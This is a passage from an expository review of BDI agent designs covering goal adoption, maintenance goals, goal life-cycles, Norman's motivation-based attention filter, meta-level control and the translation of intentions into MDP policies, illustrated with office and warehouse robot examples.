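3. It makes all the goal updates that now apply, adding goals from the library and ending those that have succeeded or failed.

Even when the agent cannot make progress on any intention, it still takes in events and updates its goals. Suppose the office robot is idle in B when its camera detects litter. It adds "RoomDirty" to its beliefs in step 2 and the cleaning goal to its intentions in step 3. It can start cleaning on the next cycle. If a clerk picks up the litter while the robot is cleaning, the robot updates its beliefs and drops the goal within the same cycle. The agent keeps requests and its own goals in one set of intentions and executes them in the same way.

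According to the accompanying text, an agent that believes ψ should "consider" adopting the goal, but the formal rule omits this consideration. Because step 3 repeats until no update applies, the agent adds every goal whose trigger it believes, even if two of them conflict. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge this and suggest a conflict test before adoption, for example to reject a goal that logically contradicts an existing one. A test for logical contradiction would not stop the office robot from adopting both "parcel in D" and "battery full" with 20 units left, because the two states are logically compatible.

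### Is this more than reaction?

CANPLAN2 is only partly proactive by the standard in *Making Robots Proactive through Equilibrium Maintenance*, where Grosinger, Pecora and Saffiotti say that a proactive robot should be able to generate and select its own goals and pursue activities that achieve them. A CANPLAN2 agent generates and pursues goals, but the library gives it no way to select among them.

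A critic could go further and call the library reaction one level up. The triggers are beliefs, and an AgentSpeak programmer could write much the same thing as

+RoomDirty : ¬Busy ← !clean

Sardina and Padgham compare their rules to "automatic events" in the JACK language. In *Keeping a Clear Separation between Goals and Plans*, Caval, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Taillibert (2014) describe agents whose goals come from trigger rules as almost "reactive", and object that such agents cannot look ahead.

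The two rules differ slightly. The AgentSpeak rule triggers only when the robot notices the dirt. If the robot is busy then, the context condition fails and the opportunity passes, unless the programmer writes another rule for when the robot becomes free. The library rule depends on a condition that the agent checks on every cycle, so a robot that was busy when the litter appeared will adopt the cleaning goal once it is idle.

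But neither rule involves the future. CANPLAN2 does have a lookahead construct, Plan(P), which lets the agent check before it acts that some way of executing P will succeed. The agent uses this to decide how to achieve a goal it already has. Nothing in the library is for predicting what will happen if the agent doesn't adopt a goal.

A programmer could get around this by giving the agent beliefs about the future. If ψ were "the battery will run out before I get back", the same rule would make the robot charge in advance, but the anticipation would come from whatever produced that belief. The objection also applies to designs with numerical motivation strengths. The MADbot rover, for example, responds to a current reading when it adopts its recharging goal, because the trigger is its present charge crossing a threshold. CANPLAN2 agents take the initiative in that they clean without being asked,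 but the library's rules alone don't make them anticipate anything.

### When the reason for a goal disappears

A related weakness is that the agent uses the trigger ψ only when it adds the goal, so the goal remains even if ψ later becomes false. Sardina and Padgham list every reason for which a CANPLAN2 agent can drop a declarative goal, and a trigger becoming false is not among them. The agent can drop the goal if it believes that the goal, or a higher goal it served, has succeeded or failed. It can also do so if it got stuck and found another way to achieve a higher goal, or if the goal belongs to a larger planning problem that turns out to have no solution.

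In the cleaning example, the programmer fills this gap by specifying when the goal ends. The success condition ends it if the room stops being dirty, but if the robot becomes busy, only the failure condition "HasWork" can end it. This is useful because cleaning may itself make the robot busy, and if the goal ended whenever its trigger became false, the robot would then stop cleaning as soon as it started.

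The condition for dropping a goal must not hold while the goal's trigger does, though. If "HasWork" becomes true while "Busy" is still false, the robot drops the cleaning goal. But the trigger still holds and the goal is no longer among the robot's intentions, so the library adds it again in the same cycle.

In other cases an agent clearly should drop a goal when the reason for it has gone. Hübner and colleagues describe a robot going to the fridge because its owner wants a beer. If the owner changes their mind, the robot should stop. Their pattern represents the motivation explicitly as a belief m and adds a rule that drops the goal when the agent no longer holds that belief. Sardina and Padgham call an agent that does this "open-minded", and place their own agents between "single-minded" and "open-minded". A CANPLAN2 programmer can get the same effect by including "the owner no longer wants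 a beer" in the goal's failure condition, which Sardina and Padgham intend to cover goals that are no longer required.

What an agent does next also depends on whether it treats a goal that has become pointless as a success or a failure, though neither label fits. In Hübner and colleagues' pattern, a goal whose motivation disappears counts as a success, so any larger plan continues from the next step. If a robot plans to go to the fridge, take a beer and bring it back, and the motivation for going to the fridge disappears while it is in the hallway, it may try to take a beer there, unless the larger goal depends on the same motivation. In CANPLAN2 the goal would count as a failure, and the robot might look for another way to get the beer.

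Caval and colleagues tie a goal more directly to its reason. A goal stays "desirable" only while the beliefs that justified adopting it still hold, and the agent aborts it when they don't. In one example, a Mars rover hands over an experiment to another rover because it believes that rover is free. If an observation shows that the other rover isn't free, the goal fails automatically, and the first rover tries to do the experiment itself.

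### Waiting for a breach or preventing it

Sardina and Padgham restrict their library to goals of achieving something, so it cannot directly hold a maintenance goal such as "keep the battery above 20". A programmer can imitate one with a rule that adopts the goal of a full battery whenever the level is 20 or less. This is a reactive maintenance goal, because the agent waits for the condition to fail and then restores it.

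Van Riemsdijk and colleagues express the difference in temporal logic, where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The full demand is □φ, that φ never becomes false. A reactive maintenance goal demands only

□(¬φ → ◇φ)

that whenever φ is false, it eventually becomes true again. Their agent activates the goal when φ fails and suspends it, without ever dropping it, once φ holds again. It checks φ only when no plan for the goal is running. This detail is useful for a battery, since a robot that checked during charging could unplug itself at 21 units. They leave the full demand aside as much harder, because preventing a breach may require the agent to refrain from actions as well as to take them.

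Harland, Morley and colleagues (2013), in *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents*, provide for both kinds of response in a single construct:

maintain(κ, C, R, P, S, F)

Here κ is the condition for adopting the goal, C is the condition to maintain, and S and F are the success and failure conditions. The agent adopts the recovery goal R when it believes C is false, and the preventive goal P when it predicts that C will become false. In the paper's example, a rover must keep its battery at 10 per cent or more. It charges to at least 30 per cent if the battery has fallen below that level, and to at least 60 per cent if it predicts that the battery will.

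The office robot shows why prediction is useful. Suppose it is in D with 40 units of charge and has to fetch a parcel from A and bring it back to D. The errand takes six moves, which use 30 units, but the battery has to stay above 20.

A reactive robot reaches A with 25 units of charge. The condition still holds, so it picks up the parcel next to the charger and leaves. In B the battery reaches 20, so the condition fails. The robot returns to A with 15 units, charges and sets out again. It delivers the parcel after eight moves.

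Before leaving D, a robot that predicts its battery level calculates that it would finish with 10 (40 minus 30), so it adopts the goal of charging first. It charges in A, picks up the parcel and returns to D. This takes six moves, and the battery never falls below 25.

How well prediction works depends on how far ahead the robot looks. On this errand, looking one move ahead would have been enough, because the robot would have foreseen the breach while it was next to the charger. If the errand is reversed, so that the robot starts in A with 40 units and fetches a parcel from D, a robot that looks one move ahead doesn't foresee the breach until it is in D. By then it has 25 units left and the charger is three moves away, too far to reach without going below the floor. It would have needed to forecast the whole errand before leaving A. But if the forecast has no limit, a robot that expects to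 keep working will always foresee an empty battery and so always have a reason to charge.

Neither Harland and colleagues nor a later adaptation of such goals, *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, settles this question. Both treat prediction as a function that comes from outside the goal, and in the later work the agent's designer must supply it. To forecast the errand, that function needs information about the route and the resources it takes. Proactive maintenance therefore needs information from the planning part of the agent, as selecting compatible goals did in Luck and d'Inverno's framework.

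### The life of a goal

An agent that gets goals from requests, plans and its own predictions will often have to suspend one goal to pursue another. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues illustrate this in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals* with a rescue robot, Alpha, searching for survivors of an air crash. Alpha suspends its search when another robot calls for help, and resumes it after hearing that the help is no longer needed. Later, with 30 minutes of battery left and at least 15 minutes of travel to its search area, it decides to recharge before resuming. If the return trip took as long, it would have had no time to search without recharging.

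Harland and colleagues' fuller account gives every goal one of five states:

- Pending: the agent has the goal under consideration but isn't acting on it.
- Monitoring: the agent is watching the condition of a maintenance goal, which holds for now.
- Active: the agent is pursuing the goal, or restoring or protecting the condition of a maintenance goal.
- Suspended: the agent has paused the goal and may resume it.
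- Aborting: the agent is cleaning up before it discards the goal.

Dropping a goal discards it at once, while aborting it lets the agent finish tidily, for instance by notifying mission control that it is abandoning an experiment. A suspended goal can return to Active, or to Pending if the agent needs to reconsider it. The agent makes all applicable state changes before it executes any plan step, so an experiment cannot use up battery while a battery warning is waiting to be handled.

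Harland and colleagues work through a rover's day on Mars in 30 stages. The rover starts a four-step experiment at dawn while monitoring its battery. During the third step it predicts that the battery will fall too low, so it suspends the experiment, charges and resumes. During the fourth step it sees an interesting rock and suspends the experiment again to analyse it. Dusk is near when it finishes the analysis, so it aborts the experiment, saves the partial results and drives back to base. A prototype of about 750 lines of Prolog reproduces the sequence. This shows that the rules can run together, but Harland and colleagues didn't compare the rover's performance with that of any other design.

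Under these rules, an agent drops an achievement goal if it can't find a plan for it. If that goal was the recovery goal of a maintenance goal, the agent drops the maintenance goal too. This is a weakness because an office robot that found the charger out of order could lose its goal of staying charged and fail to charge even after a repair. A motivation would persist after the failure and produce a new charging goal later. Harland and colleagues suggest, as a partial remedy for future work, that the agent try the recovery goal if the preventive one fails.

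Priorities are also easy to get wrong, because each goal has its own rules about which other goals suspend it. In the text, returning to base ranks above investigating rocks, but the printed rules suspend the return while the rover is investigating a rock. The example works only because the rover finishes with the rock before it begins to return.

The account doesn't explain where goals come from or why an agent suspends or resumes them. When the agent decides to suspend goal g, the formula suspend(g) appears among its beliefs and the rules carry out the consequences. Those decisions could come from motivations, but the life-cycle doesn't depend on them.

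### Scheduling around a maintenance goal

*Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares reaction with prediction and also varies how the agent chooses its next step. Its scheduler, SAM, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations at random and concentrates on the promising ones. Each branch of the tree advances one intention by one action, and the node it leads to records the resulting state of the agent and its surroundings. When the search reaches its computing limit, the agent takes the best action found.

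In SAM's reactive version, a recovery plan becomes available only after the maintenance condition fails, and the agent may still pursue its other goals for a while. In the proactive version, recovery plans are always available, so the search can insert a trip to the charger wherever it helps.

The test used a simulated Mars rover on a grid of 20 × 20 cells, with a charging depot in the centre. The rover had a battery of 40 units, used one unit per move, and had to visit randomly chosen cells. Wu and colleagues varied the number of cells to visit from 1 to 15 and averaged the results over 100 runs. SAM performed 100 search iterations in each decision cycle, with 10 simulations per iteration. The test compared SAM's two versions with an older pair of methods, one reactive and one proactive, that did not use tree search.

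The reactive methods had to keep the battery above 20, while the proactive ones only had to keep it above the number of moves needed to get back to the depot to recharge. Needing a higher minimum is one disadvantage of not predicting. A corner can be about 20 moves from the depot, so an agent that notices a problem only after the battery falls below the minimum needs that reserve everywhere, even next to the depot.

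All four methods visited every cell, so Wu and colleagues compared them by battery power used. The older reactive method used the most, followed by the older proactive method, reactive SAM and proactive SAM. Prediction therefore saved power under either kind of scheduling, but better scheduling saved more, since reactive SAM used less power than the older proactive method. Wu and colleagues attribute SAM's advantage to its search's ability to find synergies, such as a single move that serves two visits.

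Each move used exactly one unit of battery power, so the rover could predict its consumption perfectly. A robot with an ageing battery or on a slippery floor would gain less from prediction and might have to go back to the larger reserve. The published comparison measures battery use but not computing time, although SAM runs 1,000 simulations in each decision cycle.

### Should the same plan adopt goals and act?

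In most BDI languages, a plan can mix physical actions with new goals. The office robot's delivery plan, for example, contains the subgoal "get to C" and the action "pick up the parcel". Caval and colleagues argue that designers should forbid such mixed plans. Adopting a goal can start a long chain of further goals and plans, so someone reading a mixed plan can't easily tell where the agent's behaviour ends or which decisions are hidden several levels down.

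They divide plans into action plans, which act on the world but adopt no goals, and goal plans, whose only action is to adopt a goal. A goal plan can also wait, test beliefs, receive messages, run branches in parallel and repeat itself. The delivery plan would become a goal plan that adopts four goals in order: the robot is in C, the parcel is on board, the robot is in D, and the parcel is in D. Action plans would handle moving, picking up and putting down.

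Caval and colleagues tried this at Thales Airborne Systems on Interloc, a simulated maritime patrol in which an aircraft locates boats. The aircraft's instrument detects only the direction of a boat's radar signal, so the aircraft has to combine many bearings to locate each moving boat. Typically 20 to 30 agents and supporting programs run at once. The aircraft's five main goals are to initialise the system, move one step, measure bearings, process a measurement and answer a request for display.

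After initialisation, four loops run in parallel. Two run on the aircraft's own timing, adopting the goal of moving or measuring after a set delay. The other two wait for messages and adopt a goal when a measurement or a display request arrives. The goal level therefore includes both self-timed and reactive behaviour. In the earlier design, the "move" goal covered the whole flight, and the loop and its timing were inside an action plan. Once "move" meant a single step, a reader could see the timing without opening the action plans.

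Caval and colleagues report that debugging became much easier, because errors appeared as failed goals that the programmer had to handle. They also found it easy to turn the aircraft into an unmanned one with more freedom to choose its path. These are the developers' own impressions, not backed by measurements. The redesign also gave the agents explicit goals for the first time, so the separation of plans can't account for all of the improvement.

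The ban has drawbacks. The office robot previously needed only a delivery plan and a plan for moving, but now needs one goal plan and three action plans. Existing programs are awkward to convert, and Caval and colleagues got a better result by redesigning an agent from scratch than by translating it. A single large goal plan is also rigid and becomes hard to follow as the agent grows, so they split the aircraft's goal plan into several levels. This restores some of the depth they had wanted to avoid, although only goals appear at the upper levels.

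Goal plans also make it harder to add goals later. Before the office robot can water the plants, its designer has to decide where watering fits among the existing goals. With trigger rules like those in CANPLAN2's library, the designer can add one rule and leave the others unchanged, but the new goal may interfere with deliveries without anyone noticing.

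## How can motivations control what an agent spends its reasoning on?

An agent that adopts goals on its own initiative can end up with more goals than it has time to think about. Each one needs scheduling and planning, even if the agent can't act on it for days. In *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, Norman (1997) uses the term "cognitive overload" for an agent that spends so much effort on search and bookkeeping that it no longer reaches any useful decision. Working out the best combination of goals to think about would not help, because that problem is itself NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Luck and d'Inverno's schema has a similar problem, because it has 2ⁿ sets of goals to compare.

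Norman, who developed the idea with Derek Long, therefore wanted a fallible mechanism that needs little computation to keep most goals away from the planner until they are worth planning for.

### Two earlier filters

The compatibility filter in Bratman and colleagues' design already reduces deliberation by discarding options that clash with the agent's plans. Norman objects that the filter ignores how busy the agent is. If a hundred new options are all compatible with its plans, the agent has to consider them all, and scheduling and refining those it adopts may overload it.

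Beaudoin and Sloman's motive-processing architecture deals directly with load. They illustrated it with a simulated nursemaid who watches over babies in a nursery with ditches, can see only one room at a time, and has to act before a baby falls in. The architecture has three parts. The first creates goals, or reactivates existing ones, in response to the nursemaid's beliefs. The second, goal management, deliberates about the goals that reach it. The third, meta-management, monitors and controls goal management. A filter between the first two parts lets fewer goals through when the nursemaid is busy.

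According to Norman, Beaudoin described what the filter's threshold should depend on but did not specify how to compute it. Norman also thought both designs neglected time. A goal for next week can pass either filter today and take up effort the agent could have spent on something due this afternoon.

### How an alarm works

Norman's example is a robot that runs a warehouse. It has lasting motivations to stay charged, keep the shelves stocked, prepare customers' orders, keep the rooms tidy and know the temperature of the cold rooms. (Norman calls these "motives" and uses "motivation" for the pressure behind a single goal.) Norman gives a strength to each goal, whereas Luck and d'Inverno's triple gives one to each motivation.

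The robot creates some goals in reaction to events. When it reads a new order, it decides whether the customer is reliable and the order profitable, and if so adopts the goal of preparing it. It has to create other goals in anticipation. Orders arrive in a book in the office, so a robot elsewhere in the warehouse can't react to them and needs a goal to go and check the book. It creates these goals without deliberating. For instance, once it has checked the temperature of room A, it replaces that goal with a new one to check again, with a deadline four hours later. Other goals follow a timetable, such as preparing an order that one customer collects every Monday and Thursday at 10:00.

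Each goal then waits inside an alarm, a record with a changing intensity. The alarm stores the goal's importance i, the time d before which there is no point in acting, the deadline, and an estimate of how long the work will take. Subtracting the estimate from the deadline gives the latest sensible starting time, m. The intensity at time t is

- f(t) = 0 before d,
- f(t) = i × (t − d) / (m − d) between d and m,
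- f(t) = i after m.

For example, order 5 in Norman's simulation has an importance of 10. The robot can usefully start on it from 9:00, the work takes an hour, and the customer comes at 17:00, so the latest start is 16:00. At 13:00, four of the seven hours between those times have passed, so the intensity is 10 × 4/7 = 5.71. Because intensity rises as the latest start approaches, an unimportant goal that is due now can have a higher intensity than an important one due tonight.

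Circumstances can also change the intensity. When the robot can easily achieve a goal that is already worth achieving, the intensity jumps to its maximum. At 6:05 in the simulation, the robot is about to order frozen pizza, and the alarm for restocking yoghurt rises from 4.4 to 7 because one bulk order could cover both. Prior commitments bring an alarm forward. At 9:00, the robot plans to work on one order until 10:00, and it has another due at noon that should take two hours. That leaves just two hours for the second order, and the estimate might be ten or twenty minutes too low, so the robot brings the alarm forward by three hours, which puts it at full intensity immediately.

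### How the threshold moves

The robot considers a goal only when the intensity of the goal's alarm exceeds a threshold. It has a target for how many alarms should trigger in each cycle, and it raises the threshold when more trigger and lowers it when fewer do. The target falls as the robot commits more of its time, and commitments in the near future count most.

Suppose that a tenth of the alarms are above the threshold at any moment. With 20 alarms, two trigger in each cycle. If the number of alarms doubles, four would trigger, so the robot raises the threshold until only a twentieth of them exceed it, and the number goes back to two. (Norman's formal definitions have this rule the wrong way round. They lower the threshold when too many alarms trigger, which would let even more through.)

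The threshold cannot exceed the average importance of the actions in the robot's plan, again weighted towards those it will perform soon. This limit lets a busy robot still respond to something more important than its current work. For example, if a robot has filled its next two hours with tidying, which has an importance of 5, its threshold cannot rise above 5, so an order with an importance of 10 can interrupt the robot once the order's intensity passes 5.

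When an alarm triggers, the robot does one of three things with the goal:

- It activates the goal, which passes to the planner, and deletes the alarm. It does this only if it can achieve the goal reasonably soon, alongside any planned work that is at least as important.
- It discards the goal, because somebody has already achieved it, because it has become impossible, or because one of the reasons for adopting it no longer holds.
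- It postpones the goal. Norman's term is "mitigation". The intensity drops to a minimum and then climbs again, so the robot reconsiders the goal later. These reminders become more frequent as the latest starting time approaches.

Discarding goals in this way partly fills the gap in CANPLAN2, whose agents adopt a goal for a reason but don't check whether that reason still holds. Norman's robot records that it accepted an order because the customer was reliable, and drops the order if the customer has since proved unreliable. But it checks only when the alarm triggers, so a pointless goal can stay in the store for a long time. This does little harm, because the robot spends hardly any reasoning on a goal until its alarm triggers.

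### A Monday afternoon in the warehouse

Norman's simulation runs from 6:00 on a Monday to 5:00 on Tuesday. It begins with 29 goals, of which only one, tidying room C, is active. The log for the afternoon shows alarms triggering and the robot postponing some of the goals:

| Time | Threshold | Alarms that trigger (intensity) | The robot's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | 5.5 | check rooms A and B (6.55 each), order 5 (5.71) | activate both checks, postpone order 5 |
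| 14:00 | 5.5 | recharge (6.67), order 6 (5.88) | recharge, postpone order 6 |
| 14:05 | 5.5 | save the stock in room A (6.0), check the order book (8) | activate both |
| 15:00 | 5.5 | order 5 (5.71) | activate |
| 16:00 | 6 | none | carry on with order 5 |
| 17:00 | 6 | order 6 (7.94) | activate |

When the robot checked room A, it found that the freezer had failed. Moving the stock had an importance of 12, would take half an hour and had to be finished by 14:40, so the latest start was 14:10. The alarm for this task had an intensity of 0 at 14:00 and 6.0 at 14:05, enough to pass the threshold. The order-book alarm triggered at the same moment. Its schedule alone would have given it an intensity of only 1, but the robot was in the office to recharge, next to the book, and this opportunity raised the intensity to 8.

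The robot activated both postponed orders before their latest starting times, 16:00 for order 5 and 17:30 for order 6. But it did not consider tidying room E until 20:00, four hours after the 16:00 deadline in the log. Tidying the room had an importance of 5, and its alarm reached that maximum at 14:00, when the threshold was 5.5. The threshold did not fall back to 5 until 20:00. This is arguably the right result for an untidy room, since the robot spent the afternoon on a failed freezer and paying customers.

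The simulation is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the alarms ran automatically. Norman supplied the plans, the sensor readings, the decisions about each goal and the threshold by hand. The log therefore shows that alarms rise, trigger and recover as intended when somebody chooses sensible thresholds, but not that the robot could find those thresholds by itself. The log also could not have revealed the reversed rule in the definitions.

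### Failures with many goals and with few

One weakness Norman discusses is that, when the robot has many pressing goals, the threshold can stay above a minor goal's maximum intensity. The robot may then miss an easy opportunity to achieve the minor goal, or let its deadline pass, without ever considering it.

Norman argues that this is usually acceptable by adapting an old puzzle in which Nell is tied to a railway track and Dudley means to rescue her. It is lunchtime, so Dudley's goal of eating is near its full intensity. Because the rescue is urgent and important, his threshold is high and he never thinks of lunch. If he is already eating when he notices Nell, the ceiling stays low because lunch is unimportant, and the rescue interrupts him at once.

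Hiding a goal that the robot's current plan will make impossible is harder to defend. The design looks for such dangers and brings the endangered goal's alarm forward when it finds one. But if the threshold is above the goal's maximum, the alarm still doesn't trigger, and the robot discovers the conflict only after its plan has made the goal impossible. Considering the danger briefly, without deciding whether to pursue the goal, would have been enough, but the design does not allow that.

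Hiding goals can also waste effort when nothing goes wrong. Norman describes a robot that has to collect its benefit money from one office and visit a job centre. It plans the first errand, and perhaps sets out on it, before the alarm for the second triggers. It then has to interrupt the errand, go to the job centre and come back. A planner with both goals from the start would have put them in a better order. Norman expects such losses to be limited, because the alarms for demanding goals trigger well in advance.

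The opposite problem arises at night. With no orders to prepare, the threshold in the simulation falls as low as 2.5, so the robot activates goals long before they are pressing. Norman compares this to boredom. Activating goals early is mostly harmless, since an idle robot might as well check a freezer early. But the robot can't use the quiet hours to think ahead. An alarm stays at zero until its goal is worth acting on, so the robot will not check at 2:00 whether it has the stock for the next afternoon's orders. People, by contrast, report thinking about later tasks at quiet moments.

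Alarms don't limit the robot's reasoning about whether to accept an order, because it has to make that decision before it can set an alarm for the order. A customer who sent a hundred orders at once could overload the robot with these decisions. Norman suggests that the robot first adopt the goal of considering the order, which takes little reasoning to adopt and which a filter like Beaudoin and Sloman's could hold back while the robot is busy. The alarm design would have to be extended to do this.

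### Motivations as a language for the meta-level

A designer can change how important a goal is to Norman's robot, but not how importance and time control the robot's attention. In 2007, Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck proposed letting designers describe this kind of control in terms of motivations. *Extending agent languages for autonomy* (Meneguzzi 2008) summarises the proposal as a meta-level component for BDI agents, built on a model of motivation and a description language based on that model. In this account, meta-level reasoning lets an agent consider a goal before committing to it and a course of action before executing it.

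Motivations then both explain why the agent has a goal and control its reasoning about goals. This is convenient for a designer, who can state what matters to the robot and leave the selection procedure to the component, but changing a motivation can have unintended effects. If a designer strengthens the energy motivation because the robot keeps running out of charge, the robot may adopt charging goals more often but also spend less time reasoning about everything else.

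Meneguzzi reports that an experiment showed the component was effective, but the summary gives no figures for how much the agent gained or how much computing the component used.

The same summary describes another use of the meta-level, unrelated to motivation. An agent that receives a set of social norms edits its own plan library, suppressing plans that would break a prohibition and creating plans to meet its obligations. Suppressing a plan can also reduce reasoning, because the agent no longer has to consider it each time a matching event occurs. An office robot told to keep out of room B during meetings could suppress its plans for tidying B until the ban ends.

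### Writing the control by hand

Since the 1980s, programmers had been controlling BDI agents' reasoning without using motivations. The Procedural Reasoning System, an early BDI system, represents part of its own state, such as which plans currently apply, so a programmer can write meta-plans that respond to facts about the system's reasoning. JACK's meta-level plans do the same.

Other systems give the programmer more control, or make common kinds of control easier to write. Michael Winikoff wrote an interpreter for AgentSpeak in AgentSpeak itself, so a programmer can change how an agent selects plans by editing the interpreter. In Jadex, a BDI system based on Java, the programmer handles conflicts between goals by declaring that one kind of goal inhibits another, or by limiting how many goals of one kind can be active together. The system enforces these declarations while the agent runs.

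In *Meta-APL*, Doan (2013) argues that BDI languages let programmers write flexible plans but usually build in a single deliberation strategy, perhaps with a few adjustable settings. In meta-APL, the programmer writes the strategy in the same language as the agent's ordinary program. The agent's state includes the key steps of its execution cycle, and rules can inspect and change them. To show this flexibility, Doan translated programs from two other languages, Jason and 3APL, into meta-APL along with their deliberation strategies, and obtained equivalent behaviour.

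In MIDCA, the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture, the object level and the meta-level each run a complete cycle. The object level perceives the world, selects goals, plans and acts. The meta-level works like a second agent whose environment is the object level's reasoning. It monitors a record of that reasoning and can intervene, for instance by changing the goal that the object level is working on.

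The office robot shows how control through motivations differs from control written by hand. Suppose a parcel is waiting, the battery is not full, and the robot has time to plan for only one goal. With motivations, the designer could keep the earlier strengths (100 minus the battery level for energy, 50 for a waiting parcel) and have the robot plan for the goal of the strongest motivation. If they are equal, the robot would plan for delivery.

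A hand-written meta-plan for the same choice could be:

- When "robot charged" and "parcel delivered" both need a plan, plan for "robot charged" if the battery is below 50.
- Otherwise, plan for "parcel delivered".

A designer following Jadex's style would declare that charging inhibits delivery while the battery is below 50 units. All three versions choose charging at 45 units and delivery at 60, so an observer can't tell from the robot's behaviour which one the designer wrote.

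The versions differ in how much the designer must specify to add a goal. To add tidying to the first version, the designer sets one more strength, such as 20 for each untidy room, and the robot can then rank all three goals. With the meta-plan, the designer has to specify how tidying compares with both charging and delivery. Ten goals would require 45 such comparisons, although a designer who is content with a fixed ranking can write a single list.

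Exceptions are easier to write by hand in a meta-plan than to express through motivation strengths. In the earlier case, where the energy motivation took over just as the robot was about to put a parcel down, the designer can add "unless the robot is holding a parcel at its address" to the meta-plan. In the motivation version, the designer could raise the delivery strength to 60 in that situation, but would then have to check that 60 doesn't also outrank something it shouldn't, such as three untidy rooms or a battery at 41. The reason is also written out in the meta-plan, whereas a person reading "60" has to work out what the number is for.

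### Does the control cost more than it saves?

In all these designs, deciding what to think about also takes time. If the meta-level reasoned as carefully as the object level, the agent might need a further level to decide how long the meta-level should run, and so on. Norman avoids this regress with a mechanical filter that reads each alarm by evaluating a short formula. With 28 inactive goals, the robot evaluates 28 formulas and never compares sets of goals. Aaron Sloman had recommended "fast but stupid" subsystems for this job, and Norman accepts the stupidity in exchange for the speed.

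The robot uses computation for deliberation as well as for the filter, because every alarm that triggers makes it deliberate. This deliberation achieves little if the robot then postpones the goal. In the simulation, the robot considered checking the temperature of room A at 6:00, 6:05 and 7:00, and postponed the goal each time before activating it at 8:00. The log lists 46 occasions between 6:00 and 20:00 when an alarm triggered, and the robot postponed the goal on 15 of them, about a third.

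However, the robot read its alarms more than 500 times over the same period, so on more than nine readings in ten it did not have to reason about the goal. The threshold was only partly responsible. At 13:00, 31 alarms failed to trigger, but 25 of them were at zero because their goals were not yet worth acting on. An ordinary calendar would have filtered out those 25, so the moving threshold, the more complicated part of the design, accounted for only the other six.

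Hiding six goals saves the robot time only if considering them would take longer than reading its alarms. The robot had 34 alarms to read at 13:00, which would take 34 milliseconds at, say, one millisecond each. If considering a goal takes 200 milliseconds, hiding six saves 1,200 milliseconds of reasoning. If considering a goal takes only 5 milliseconds, hiding six saves 30, so the robot would do better to consider them all. The filter is therefore most useful to agents with slow planners, provided that it doesn't hide goals they urgently need to consider.

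Norman argues that the overheads are low but does not time the program. In earlier experiments that varied how readily an agent considered alternatives to its current intentions, considering fewer alternatives improved performance up to a point. Norman points out that the alternatives the agent did consider were also more likely to fit its existing plans, so the improvement could have come from either the smaller number or the better fit.

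Hand-written control also takes computation. A meta-plan may need to run only when there is a choice to make, so it can take less computation than updating every motivation on every cycle if goals rarely compete. An interpreter written in the agent's own language adds work to every step, even when there is nothing to decide. The equivalence that Doan establishes for meta-APL doesn't show how much computation it needs, because it is a "weak bisimulation", which requires two programs to match each other's visible steps but ignores internal ones. A translated agent could therefore meet this requirement and still take much longer to choose each action.

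## Can an agent's intentions be translated into the policy of a Markov decision process?

A BDI agent works out what to do while it runs, and the meta-level controls described so far are all meant to reduce the computation this takes. An agent with an MDP policy has done its computation beforehand and only looks up the action for its current state. Since both agents choose an action in a given state, it should be possible to compare them state by state, and perhaps to convert one into the other.

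*On Partially Observable MDPs and BDI Models* (Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons, 2002) proposes treating a BDI agent as the specification of a partially observable MDP. The aim is to make the designer's work easier, because partially observable MDPs are hard to solve and are not always a natural way to describe a problem. The paper also outlines how to specify each model in terms of the other.

In *Rational Decision Making in Autonomous Agents*, Simari and Parsons had a different reason for the translation. Researchers had compared BDI agents' commitment strategies with one another but not with optimal behaviour, so nobody knew how far these agents fell short of it. Simari and Parsons's 2006 paper translates intentions into policies and policies into intentions.

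### What the two models share

Simari and Parsons describe an MDP agent and a BDI agent by two tuples:

- MDP agent: ⟨S, A, T, R, P, Π⟩
- BDI agent: ⟨S, A, T, B, D, I, Del, M⟩

S, A and T are the states, actions and transition function, which are the same for any two agents in the same environment. R is the reward function, P is a probability distribution over the states, and Π is a set of policies. B, D and I are the BDI agent's current beliefs, desires and intentions. Del is the deliberation component, which selects an intention to adopt, and M is the means-ends reasoner, which finds a plan for it.

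P and B both identify the agent's current state. This leaves rewards and policies to be compared with desires, intentions, Del and M. Simari and Parsons then set rewards and desires aside, because they regard rewards as only a means of determining a policy and desires as only a step towards an intention. They then ask how intentions relate to policies.

"Intention" here means a state that the agent has committed to bringing about, and an "i-plan" is a sequence of actions built to achieve a particular intention from a particular starting state. If the office robot intends to be in D, its i-plan from A is to move right three times, and its i-plan from C is to move right once.

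Unlike a policy, an i-plan covers only one path. If something pushes the robot off that path, it may need a new i-plan or even a new intention.

### When a plan obeys a policy

Let ψ be an i-plan with p actions, ψ₁ to ψₚ. Let s₀ be the starting state and sᵢ the state the agent expects to be in after the i-th action. The plan obeys a policy π if

π(sᵢ₋₁) = ψᵢ for every i from 1 to p.

A plan obeys a policy if both prescribe the same action in every state along the planned path. Suppose the robot has a parcel for D, and its policy is to move right until it reaches D and then put the parcel down. The plan "right, right, right, put down" obeys this policy from A, but a plan that turned back in B would not.

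A policy conforms to a plan if it prescribes the plan's actions in the states that actually result from carrying them out. Whether a plan obeys a policy depends only on the states the agent expects, so the two relations coincide as long as every action works. If the robot's wheels slip once, it will be in C after three moves. The plan's next action is then to put the parcel down, but the policy prescribes moving right. On this run the policy does not conform to the plan, although the plan still obeys the policy.

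### Three propositions about optimal plans

Simari and Parsons claim that a BDI agent's best i-plan will obey an optimal policy. They argue for this in three settings, each harder than the last:

- Proposition 1 covers an agent that can see its state and whose actions each have only one outcome. If Del always selects the intention with the highest reward, and M the i-plan with the highest reward, then the agent's i-plans obey the optimal policy.
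- Proposition 2 allows actions to have several possible outcomes. The conclusion is the same, provided that Del and M both maximise expected utility.
- Proposition 3 covers an agent that cannot see its state. Simari and Parsons replace the states with probability distributions over them, for both agents, and Proposition 2 then applies to the new states.

All three assume the agents break ties in the same way. Otherwise one could go left and the other right when both directions are equally good. As printed, the propositions also cover every intention from every state, but they can only be true of the intention that Del would select in that state. For example, a plan for going to the charger in A cannot match a policy that is taking the robot to D.

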